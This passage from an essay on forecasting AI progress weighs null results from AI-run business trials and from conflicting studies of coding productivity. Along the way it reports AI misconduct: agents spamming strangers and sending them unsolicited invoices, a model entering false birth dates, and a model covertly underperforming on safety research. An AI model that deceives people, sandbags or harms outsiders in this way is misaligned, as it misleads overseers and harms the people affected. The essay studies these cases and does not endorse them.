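The bottom half is 1 if an incapable agent can never pass. If incapable agents sometimes pass by luck, it is 1 minus the chance of a lucky pass. A null result lowers confidence whenever the power is greater than that chance, but it lowers confidence a lot only when the power is high. With no lucky passes, one failed test has these effects:

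| Power of the test | Likelihood ratio | A 50% prior becomes | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 49% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 44% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9% | 1.1% |

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober tested the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, using fossils as the example. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, then looking for one and not finding it must be some evidence that they don't, though it may be very weak because animals rarely leave fossils. Suppose the chance of finding such a fossil is 2% if the species share an ancestor and 0.1% if they don't (invented figures). A find then has a likelihood ratio of 20, whereas a fruitless search has a ratio of 0.98 and lowers a 50% probability of shared ancestry only to 49.5%.

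The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used the saying as the title of a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*. They objected to researchers calling a trial "negative" when it had merely failed to find a statistically significant difference. For example, only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack had found a significant benefit, but the trials together showed that the treatment cut deaths by 22%. Five in 24 is about what we would expect if the treatment worked and each trial had a power of around 20%. Altman and Bland's warning about such tests is compatible with Sober's argument, since a null result from a weak test is evidence, but not much.

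The power of a test also depends on what "capable" means. For the self-supporting milestone, the relevant agent is one that could just cover its costs over a year. Such an agent might fail most short business trials, while one good enough to make a fortune would pass almost any trial.

### MMM-Bench

In Andon Labs' test, Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses that they had devised themselves, with $1,000 in capital per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses launched on November 30 and ran for 77 hours on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for autonomous companies. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a payment processor, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent running it could start other agents to help.

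The rules allowed no human help and no unsolicited messages to possible customers. Refunds had to be easy, and delivery could take no more than 24 hours. The product also had to be something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
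| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

The fifteen businesses made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742 in total, so they must have spent about $3,570. Fable's revenue came mostly from same-day funeral programmes ($338) and energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316). The funeral business also had the largest loss, $503, which means it spent about $840. Across its five businesses, Fable recovered about 41 cents of each dollar it spent.

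GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, so it lost less money than the other two models. An agent that did nothing would have lost no money and beaten all three, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model is best at business.

The losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

### The update from fifteen failures

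Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that the best present models could run a self-supporting business. The forecaster assumes that trials like these are independent, that a capable agent would make a profit in 20% of them, and that an incapable agent never would. The chance that a capable agent fails all fifteen is then 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, so the forecaster's probability falls to about 3%. If 77 hours is so short that a capable agent would make a profit in only 5% of trials, the chance that it fails all fifteen is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, and the forecaster's probability falls only to about 32%. These inputs are illustrative, but the roughly tenfold difference between the results comes entirely from the success rate assumed for a capable agent.

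The test's power was probably low, because a new business pays for its website and first adverts before it has any customers, and three days is too short to learn which adverts work or to get repeat orders. Many shops that cover their costs over a year lose money in their first week. But Andon Labs supplied the accounts and the capital, and left computing out of the costs. In those respects the agents had an easier task than the one the milestone sets, which makes their failure stronger evidence.

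Every sale came through Google Ads, and Faisal reports that Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. As a rough estimate, eleven sales at 1.7% imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have brought 26 sales, worth about $1,640 at the same average price. Fable spent about $1,710, so its businesses would still have lost a little money overall, even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. Only one of the five, the permit-report business, would clearly have made a profit. That fits a power of about 20% for an agent that sells as well as people do but advertises as heavily as Fable did. A better manager would probably have cut the adverts that weren't working, which would raise the power.

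A forecaster who can't decide whether a trial's power (the chance that a capable agent succeeds) is 20% or 5% should calculate the chance of the observed failures under each value and average the results, rather than average the powers. With equal weight on each, the chance that a capable agent fails all fifteen trials is the average of 3.5% and 46%, or 25%, which lowers a 50% forecast to 20%. Using the average power of 12.5% would lower the forecast to 12%, which is too low because it ignores the chance that all fifteen trials were weak for the same reason.

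The ratio's denominator, the chance that an incapable agent fails every trial, also matters because such an agent can profit by luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's Exhibit Volume lost $18, so one order the size of Gemini's $128 sale would probably have made it profitable. If an incapable agent has a 4% chance of a lucky profit in each trial, it has a 54% chance of failing all fifteen. Fifteen failures would then lower a 50% forecast to 6% if each trial had a power of 20%, but only to 46% if the power were 5%, because a capable agent would be nearly as likely as an incapable one to fail them all.

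### Failures with a shared cause

The figure of 3% also assumes that the fifteen trials were independent, but the five businesses run by each model were not independent of one another. Every copy of GPT-6.2 Astra has had the same training, so if the model underestimates the return on advertising, all five of its businesses will advertise too little. Other causes could have affected all three models, since every business used the same platform and rules and opened on the same day in the run-up to Christmas.

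Andon Labs' sales figures for each business suggest that the model made a difference. Five of the fifteen businesses sold something, and Fable ran four of them. If those five had been spread at random across the businesses, the chance that one of the models would have run at least four is about 5%.

An invented example shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose a capable agent still makes a profit in 20% of trials on average, but the result depends mostly on whether the setup suits the agent. There is a 25% chance that it does, and then each business has an 80% chance of making a profit. If it doesn't, no business can make a profit.

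| What the trials share | Chance that a capable agent fails all fifteen | Even odds fall to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 3% |
| The setup suits or doesn't suit each model separately | 42% | 30% |
| The setup suits or doesn't suit all three models together | 75% | 43% |

For the last two rows, the forecaster would have learned little more from fifty businesses per model than from five. They would learn more from a second test with different rules, a longer period or another team's tools, because any of those changes could remove the shared cause.

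### Other business trials

In September 2026, the research group Bottleneck Labs published *7 AI models ran real businesses*, a similar test with a different setup. Seven agents, each using a different leading model, received $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on inference.

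Inference therefore cost about $400 per agent for three days. If each MMM-Bench business spent as much, inference added about $6,000 to the $2,742 they lost. The models and prices differed, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but the published losses seem to leave out a large share of the cost.

Bottleneck Labs' agents attracted only 11 genuine visitors in total. At the 4% conversion rate typical of businesses run by people, 11 visitors would produce at least one sale only 36% of the time. The lack of revenue is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents could sell to people who saw their products. It is better evidence that they couldn't find customers, which is also part of running a business.

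Much of the agents' marketing was spam. They sent 2,797 emails, and when email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't asked for. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and stopped Qwen 3.8. It also stopped Grok 4.5 for similar conduct, so at least two of the seven trials ended early. Most of the agents chose to sleep for the majority of their time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break.

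In an earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent spent 24 hours trying to promote an existing iPhone app. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. The bank's card-issuing system, which Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested properly, was broken, and the agent's login for a second card expired. A capable agent might have failed under those conditions, so these faults make the trial a weaker test of the agent's ability.

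Websites that detect and block bots also made it hard for the agent to advertise. Unlike the broken card system, which was a problem only for this test, bot blocking would affect any agent trying to support itself, so it makes the milestone harder to reach.

Andon Market, Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, has been a much longer trial. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), it opened on April 10 with $100,000 in the bank and a monthly rent of $7,500. Luna, the agent in charge, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks. That loss was almost no evidence about Luna, because even people who were optimistic about AI managers expected it. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders, who were optimistic in general, called Luna's forecast of a profit within three months unlikely, so they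 expected early losses.

By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes these figures from SFGATE, whose reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. When the reporter asked for Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Five months of losses are stronger evidence than two weeks, but the experiment's design is partly to blame. The founders left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, and buyers had to pick up a telephone receiver to learn prices.

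Luna kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. A forecaster can count these decisions as evidence against Luna's competence, but not the missing price tags.

The best way to measure the power of such a trial is to have competent people attempt it under the same conditions, which laboratory scientists call a positive control. Luna's failure would be strong evidence if experienced shopkeepers had run Andon Market with the same rent, telephone and lack of price tags and 8 in 10 had made a profit by September, but weak evidence if only 1 in 10 had. The same comparison would help with the Stockholm café, which Tuutti reported was still unprofitable in November.

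### Inability, poor elicitation and unwillingness

An agent can also fail a fair test that it was able to pass. The tester may not have got the best out of the model, which is a failure of elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and training that let a model show what it can do. Or the agent may not have tried. An illustrative forecaster could divide the possibilities like this:

| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of a null result | After a null result |
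|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is unable | 50% | 100% | 58% |
| Able, but with inadequate tools or prompts | 20% | 100% | 23% |
| Able, but holding back | 10% | 100% | 12% |
| Able, well equipped and trying | 20% | 30% | 7% |

The null result nearly rules out the last row, but the probability of inability rises only from 50% to 58%. More trials of the same kind can never raise it above 62.5% (50/80), because failure is just as likely under the second and third rows as under inability. To get past that limit, the tester has to change the tools or the incentives and see whether the agent still fails.

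Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of an experiment with Andon Labs. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small snack fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and it lost money. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. Anthropic thought many of these mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding (careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools). It also suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant discounts.

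The second phase supported this diagnosis. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the agent got software for tracking customers, a display of what it had paid for each item, and a proper web browser. New prompts made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The forced checks were among the most useful changes, and they could have helped an inexperienced human shopkeeper too.

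But Anthropic had also replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then with Sonnet 4.5, and staff were beginning to tire of asking for discounts. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from better elicitation, better models or less demanding customers. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools would have helped to separate these effects. The agents still needed a lot of human support to stack shelves and resolve problems with customers, so the second phase fell well short of the self-supporting milestone.

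Equipment may also have been at fault when Luna forgot its own lateness policy, and a more reliable memory system might have prevented that. But better memory might not have fixed Luna's next decision, which was to recommend replacing the dismissed employee with someone who had missed the first interview (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*).

GPT-6.2 Astra's result on MMM-Bench looks more like unwillingness. Faisal reports that the model asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none, and would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people ready to pay. Andon Labs explained the model's low spending by saying it had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report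 on the test, Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

The pessimism was justified, since all the businesses that advertised more heavily also lost money. But when a model doesn't try, the result is not evidence that it would do badly if it did. The earlier GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, which is some reason to doubt that the newer model simply can't manage stock and prices.

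The other two models handled such obstacles differently. Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the others passed to a human, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to do this because the dates would have been false. An owner could remove some of these obstacles by authorising the agent in advance to accept ordinary terms of service. Forms that ask for the account holder's date of birth are a harder problem, because an agent has no birth date and can't honestly enter one.

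Refusals and requests for help appear in the logs, but an agent can also hide that it is holding back. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on some safety research. The business trials show no sign of this, but a tester can't rule out unwillingness just because the agent seems to be trying.

How long the failure is likely to last depends on its cause. Someone could fix a missing tool or excessive caution next month with existing models, but if the best models are unable to run a business, success will have to wait for better ones. Since one success by anyone would meet the milestone, the forecaster should care more about what the most skilled and determined developer could achieve with a model than about how the typical agent is set up.

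### How quickly null results expire

Even a perfect test of today's models can be weak evidence about next year's. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. On December 1, 2026, the institute reported that two models from the next generation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had both broken into the network unaided in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, so the runs were somewhat easier than the institute intended.

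Someone who had concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that it couldn't do this would have been right, and someone who had extended the conclusion to the next model would have been badly wrong. To avoid this mistake, a forecaster can split a forecast for next year in two:

chance the ability exists next year = chance it exists now + (chance it doesn't exist now × chance it arrives within the year)

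A null result about present systems acts directly on the first part only. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model able to support itself already exists and, if not, a 20% chance that one will arrive within a year. The forecast for next year is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. Fifteen independent failures with a power of 20% lower the first figure from 10% to 0.4%, and the forecast falls to 20%. With a power of 5%, the first figure falls only to 4.9% and the forecast to 24%. So even the stronger version of the evidence, which all but rules out present ability, takes away less than a third of next year's probability. (These inputs are again invented.)

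How an agent failed can change the second part. An agent that nearly covered its costs is probably closer to success than one that attracted no visitors. Suppose an ability that doesn't exist yet is equally likely to be close, with a 35% chance of arriving within the year, or far off, with a 5% chance. These average to the 20% used above. If an agent is twice as likely to recover 41 cents on the dollar when the ability is close, that result raises the chance of arrival to 25%, and the forecast for next year is also about 25%. If a test instead produced no customers, and that was twice as likely when the ability is far off, the forecast would be 15%, even though both tests count as "no profit".

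According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The 41 cents gives that view some support, but that figure leaves out computing costs. If those were $400 per business, Fable would have recovered only about 19 cents of each dollar.

To complete 12 consecutive months of covering its costs before January 1, 2029, an agent has to start by the beginning of January 2028. That leaves 13 months for progress after MMM-Bench, rather than the 25 months until the deadline. A null result from December 2026 is therefore stronger evidence against this version of the milestone than against one that requires only a profitable month in 2028.

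### Repeated failures across model generations

Fifteen failures by one model may all come from a flaw that its successor lacks. If several generations fail, the problem is more likely to be something that better models don't fix. The self-supporting agent, for example, might fail because customers distrust shops run by AI, platforms block automated accounts, or competing agents push prices down to the cost of computing.

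Suppose a forecaster considers two possibilities equally likely. Either success depends on model skill, and each new generation has a 40% chance of succeeding, or there is a barrier of this kind, and each has a 2% chance.

| Generations that have failed | Chance that skill is what matters | Chance that the next generation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 21% |
| 1 | 38% | 16% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% |
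| 3 | 19% | 9% |
| 4 | 12% | 7% |

The first failure lowers the next generation's chance of success by five percentage points, and four failures lower it by two-thirds. These figures hold only if the tests have enough power to detect a success. If the trials were so short that each generation would pass only 10% of the time even when skill is what matters, four failures would lower the 50% to only 42%. As with the hope function, a forecaster with good reason to expect success by a certain generation may raise the chance for the next one after each failure, while lowering the chance that success ever comes.

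Successive generations of models also don't always fail the same test. Project Vend's customers were office workers with a fridge a few steps away, and Andon Labs provided the physical labour. Andon Market had to attract passers-by and pay San Francisco rent. The MMM-Bench businesses had to win over strangers online within three days. As models got better at the easier tasks, testers moved on to harder ones, so the latest trial will usually be one that models fail, even if they are improving quickly. Someone who read only the headlines of 2025 and 2026 would see a series of AI businesses losing money and could miss that the task had changed each time.

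Repeated failures should change a forecast most when the test stays the same, the testers keep improving the tools, and the models clearly get better at related work. Suppose Andon Labs reran MMM-Bench at the end of 2027 with models two generations newer, gave them a year instead of 77 hours, and authorised them to accept terms of service. If balances on the simulated vending machine had doubled by then but the real businesses still recovered only about 41 cents on the dollar, inexperience and lack of time would no longer plausibly explain the failure. The forecaster would have good reason to believe that a barrier outside the models was responsible, and to lower the probability for later years as well as the next one.

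## Studies that disagree and evidence counted twice

The business trials mostly agreed with one another, but studies of how much AI helps programmers report results ranging from a 19% slowdown to nearly three times as much coding activity. The size of this effect matters to forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's, which use coding uplift to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. Before averaging the results or choosing one study, a forecaster should check whether the studies measured the same thing.

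### METR's trial and its follow-up

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR from February to June 2025 (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

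Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Screen recordings showed developers spending less time writing code and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

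Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown. They warned that the result didn't rule out large speedups on small, new projects or with later models.

For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and took the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought these uplifts, the 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier, were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people running several AI agents at once found it hard to say how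 long a task had taken.

A study can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest, so AI saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds half of the 40, only 20 of the remaining 80 tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%. METR called its new data only very weak evidence about how much the speedup had grown.

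### Pull requests, releases and app use

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was making 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

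To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. This left a roughly 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the doubling reached all developers at once, so it could have come from better models and AI code reviewers or from something unrelated to AI. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

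The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. Developers later reversed no larger a share than before, though counting reversals misses many kinds of bug. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

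Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting and sharing code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active people a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, the estimated gains shrank as the work got closer to a finished product:

| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
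|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with effort such as code review. If the incoming output grows by a factor of A and the effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

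(θAᵖ + 1 − θ)^(1/p)

where θ is how heavily the stage relies on incoming output and p reflects how easily that output can replace effort. Their estimates imply a p of −3, which means that it replaces effort poorly. With an illustrative θ of 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

For the self-supporting agent, releases and app use matter more than lines of code, because customers pay for products. But the model's bottleneck is human effort, and this agent has to work without human help. It might avoid the delay of human review, or it might sell software full of mistakes a reviewer would have caught.

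### Matching each study to its question

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the studies are set out by what they measured, when and on whom:

| Study | Measure | Tools and dates | Developers | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Time per task | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 16 experts on large, mature projects | 19% more time |
| METR | Time per task | Newer tools, from August 2025 | 57, many avoiding tasks suited to AI | 4% to 18% less time |
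| He and colleagues | Pull requests | Cursor, then Claude Code, to April 2026 | 802 at a company keen on AI | 1.5 to 2.1 times as many |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits and releases | Autocomplete and agents, adopted 2022 to 2025 | Over 100,000 on GitHub | 2.8 times the commits, 1.3 times the releases |

Even the percentages need converting. The economists' predicted 39% cut in task time would mean 64% more tasks an hour, because 1/0.61 is 1.64.

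The disagreement between studies also appears within METR's first trial. Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI, but they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Someone who measured only lines of code would have reported a gain.

The age of the code matters too. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been chance. That fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects. The effect also varies with whether a project already uses AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) found that coding agents raised monthly commits by 36% in projects new to AI but by only 3% in those that already used AI code editors.

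Some studies count output per project instead of per developer. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports that average monthly commits per project fell from 19.2 to 7.7 after AI adoption. That average could fall even if every developer became more productive. A developer who used to make 20 commits a month in one project might now make 50 across five, which is 10 per project. Projects may also slow down with age, whether or not anyone uses AI.

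None of these counts measures the value of the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted while review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. Anthropic reported eight times as much code per contributor, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that the output of Anthropic's researchers had risen only about 2.5 times.

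### Variation between studies

Matching the measures doesn't remove every difference. A hierarchical model handles the rest by treating each study as an estimate of the effect in its own setting:

study's result = average effect across settings + difference in this setting + chance error

More participants reduce the chance error, but they don't show how far one setting differs from another. Suppose a forecaster is comparing two claims about programmers in general. One is that AI adds 20% to the average task time, and the other is that it cuts 20%. If the effect were the same everywhere, METR's first trial would favour the slowdown by about 300,000 to 1. If effects typically vary by about a quarter from one setting to another, it favours the slowdown by only about 3 to 1. A trial with a million developers of the same kind and the same 19% result would raise that to just 3.5 to 1. (The calculation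 uses logarithms of task time, with a chance error of 0.08, taken from the trial's confidence interval, and a spread between settings of 0 or 0.25.)

A single trial can't show how much an effect varies between settings, so a published reanalysis of METR's trial estimated that variation from collections of trials in medicine and economics. Depending on the assumptions, it put the probability that AI slowed programmers on average at 66% to 79%. Even under the assumptions that gave the least uncertainty, a new trial could find that tasks with AI take anywhere from half to 2.4 times the usual time. The effects of AI tools may vary more or less than those of medical treatments, but the trial was clearly too weak to support the confident claims people made from it.

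With more studies, researchers can estimate the spread directly. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 productivity studies published from 2022 to 2025. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.58. But true effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.47. If these effects follow a bell curve, the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between −0.6 and 1.3, and would have about a one in four chance of being negative.

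Setting explained about 36% of the variation. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were too small to distinguish from zero. A forecaster interested in companies should therefore start near the company average, and a hundred more laboratory experiments would barely change that starting point. All the studies came out before 2026, so even a perfect average would describe older tools.

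### Evidence with a shared origin

Suppose a study has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the self-supporting agent, which raises an illustrative 10% prior to 25%. If the forecaster then reads a news article about the study and multiplies the odds by 3 again, the probability rises to 50%, although the article contains no new evidence. The article's likelihood ratio should be 1, because once the study exists, a journalist is about equally likely to write about it whether or not its conclusion is true.

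It is easy to count evidence twice when the same result appears in several places. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper by Demirer and colleagues as a working paper, and MIT Sloan published an article about it with the same figures of 180% and 30%. Someone who came across the paper, the working paper and the article over a few months might remember them as three findings.

Partly dependent evidence deserves something in between. The forecaster has to estimate how likely the second result was, given the first. If that chance is 80% when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the second ratio is 1.33, and the probability rises from 25% to 31%. A few questions help to find the overlap:

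- Who first measured the number? If two reports lead back to the same measurement, it counts once.
- Do the studies share people or data? Ten developers took part in both METR experiments. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu used activity on GitHub, as Demirer and colleagues did. So did Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, who estimated that AI had raised code contributions by only 3.6%.
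- Could one mistake spoil both results? Both METR experiments relied on developers to report their own times, so a bias in how people record time spent with AI would affect both.
- Did the second source already use the first? A meta-analysis includes the studies it combines. The AI Futures Project considered METR's follow-up when estimating coding uplift, so a forecaster who adopts its dates and then adjusts them for the follow-up has counted that experiment twice.

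METR's follow-up is still useful evidence despite its overlap with the first trial. Most of its developers were new, and even the returning ones were using newer tools, so it contains information that the first trial could not.

### Greenblatt's evidence for and against faster progress

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lists mixed evidence before giving an overall forecast. In early 2026 he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. That change corresponds to a combined likelihood ratio of a little over 2.

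The main reason was AI's performance on very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI can write tests for such a task, see which ones fail and keep fixing the program, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, if the tasks didn't need many new ideas. In his own tests, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. New models had also beaten his expectations twice in a row, better scaffolding seemed to improve their performance a lot, and he expected a large increase in training compute during 2026.

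He also described evidence on the other side. The AIs often made poor judgements, and their judgement was improving more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. On a hard AI research task, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, partly because they were bad at finding good ideas. Most AI research isn't easy to check, so he expected that something else would soon hold companies up if AIs progressed only on tasks that are.

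Greenblatt didn't assign a ratio to each item. The invented ones below show why a forecaster who does should allow for overlap:

| Evidence | Ratio by itself | Ratio given the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| New models beat expectations | 2 | 2 |
| AI completes months of checkable software work | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Better scaffolding helps a lot | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Training compute will grow quickly | 1.3 | 1.3 |
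| AI judgement remains poor | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All together | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| A 15% prior becomes | 51% | 28% |

The second and third ratios shrink because the large software projects used the same new models and needed good scaffolding to succeed. Multiplying the ratios in the first column would count much of that success three times.

In a footnote, Greenblatt warns about a subtler kind of double counting. More capable AI speeds up AI research, so learning that AI is further ahead than expected also implies faster progress from now on. But his forecast already assumed that progress would accelerate as AI got closer to automating research. He now placed AI further along that trajectory, but he could not count the acceleration again as separate evidence.

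Greenblatt's results on checkable software are less relevant to the self-supporting agent. An AI can run a software test thousands of times a day, but a shop may need weeks to learn whether a new product sells, and each mistake costs money. His doubts about judgement are more relevant to this milestone than those results.

### Reading mixed evidence as support

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave mixed evidence to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two made-up studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deterred murder and the other suggesting that it didn't. The researchers swapped the methods of the two studies for half the students, so neither result always came from the better design. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and by the end both said that their original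 views had grown stronger.

Part of this behaviour is reasonable, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a flawed study. Suppose two readers agree that any study of AI and programmers has a 70% chance of being sound. Sound studies point in the right direction 90% of the time, and flawed ones half the time. An enthusiast thinks there is a 90% chance that AI speeds programmers up, while a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance. Both read one study that reports a speedup and another, equally good, that reports a slowdown.

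The enthusiast should now put the chance that the slowdown study is sound at 46%, against 79% for the other one. The sceptic should think the reverse. But the two likelihood ratios cancel, so the enthusiast should stay at 90% and the sceptic at 10%. If the enthusiast instead recalculates each study's ratio using 46% and 79%, the forecast rises to 95%. The same mistake takes the sceptic down to 5%. Each has counted their prior twice, first in judging the studies and then in updating on them. (These numbers are invented.)

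Later work questioned how far the students' views had moved. Arthur Miller and colleagues reported in 1993 that people said their attitudes had become more extreme, but that measurements taken before and after mostly didn't show this.

Other researchers argued that people's views can rationally move apart after they see the same evidence. The philosopher Thomas Kelly pointed out in 2008 that people look harder for flaws in studies they disagree with. If they find real flaws, they have evidence that the other side lacks, though they should remember that they searched one study more thoroughly. In 2014 Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed that people who follow Bayes' rule can update in opposite directions on the same evidence if their background beliefs differ.

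At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that received written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A forecaster who thinks reviewers comment mainly on bad code could conclude that AI was writing good code. Another who thinks the reviewers were overwhelmed could conclude that they were missing bad code. The number of pull requests per reviewer had doubled, which favours the second explanation, and both forecasters could agree to check how many bugs reached customers.

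In a 1984 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. This reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. Someone who dismisses METR's first trial because it had only 16 developers could ask whether they would have objected to that number if the trial had found that AI made developers 19% faster.

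## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Few people can examine every trial, benchmark and study of AI, so many forecasts start from other people's opinions. The usual sources are AI researchers, superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting contests), AI company staff and the general public. Their answers can differ by decades, even within one group when nearly the same question is asked in two ways. By late 2026, enough forecasts had reached their target dates to be compared with events. Almost everyone had underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but forecasts of small economic effects had held up.

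### Who answers

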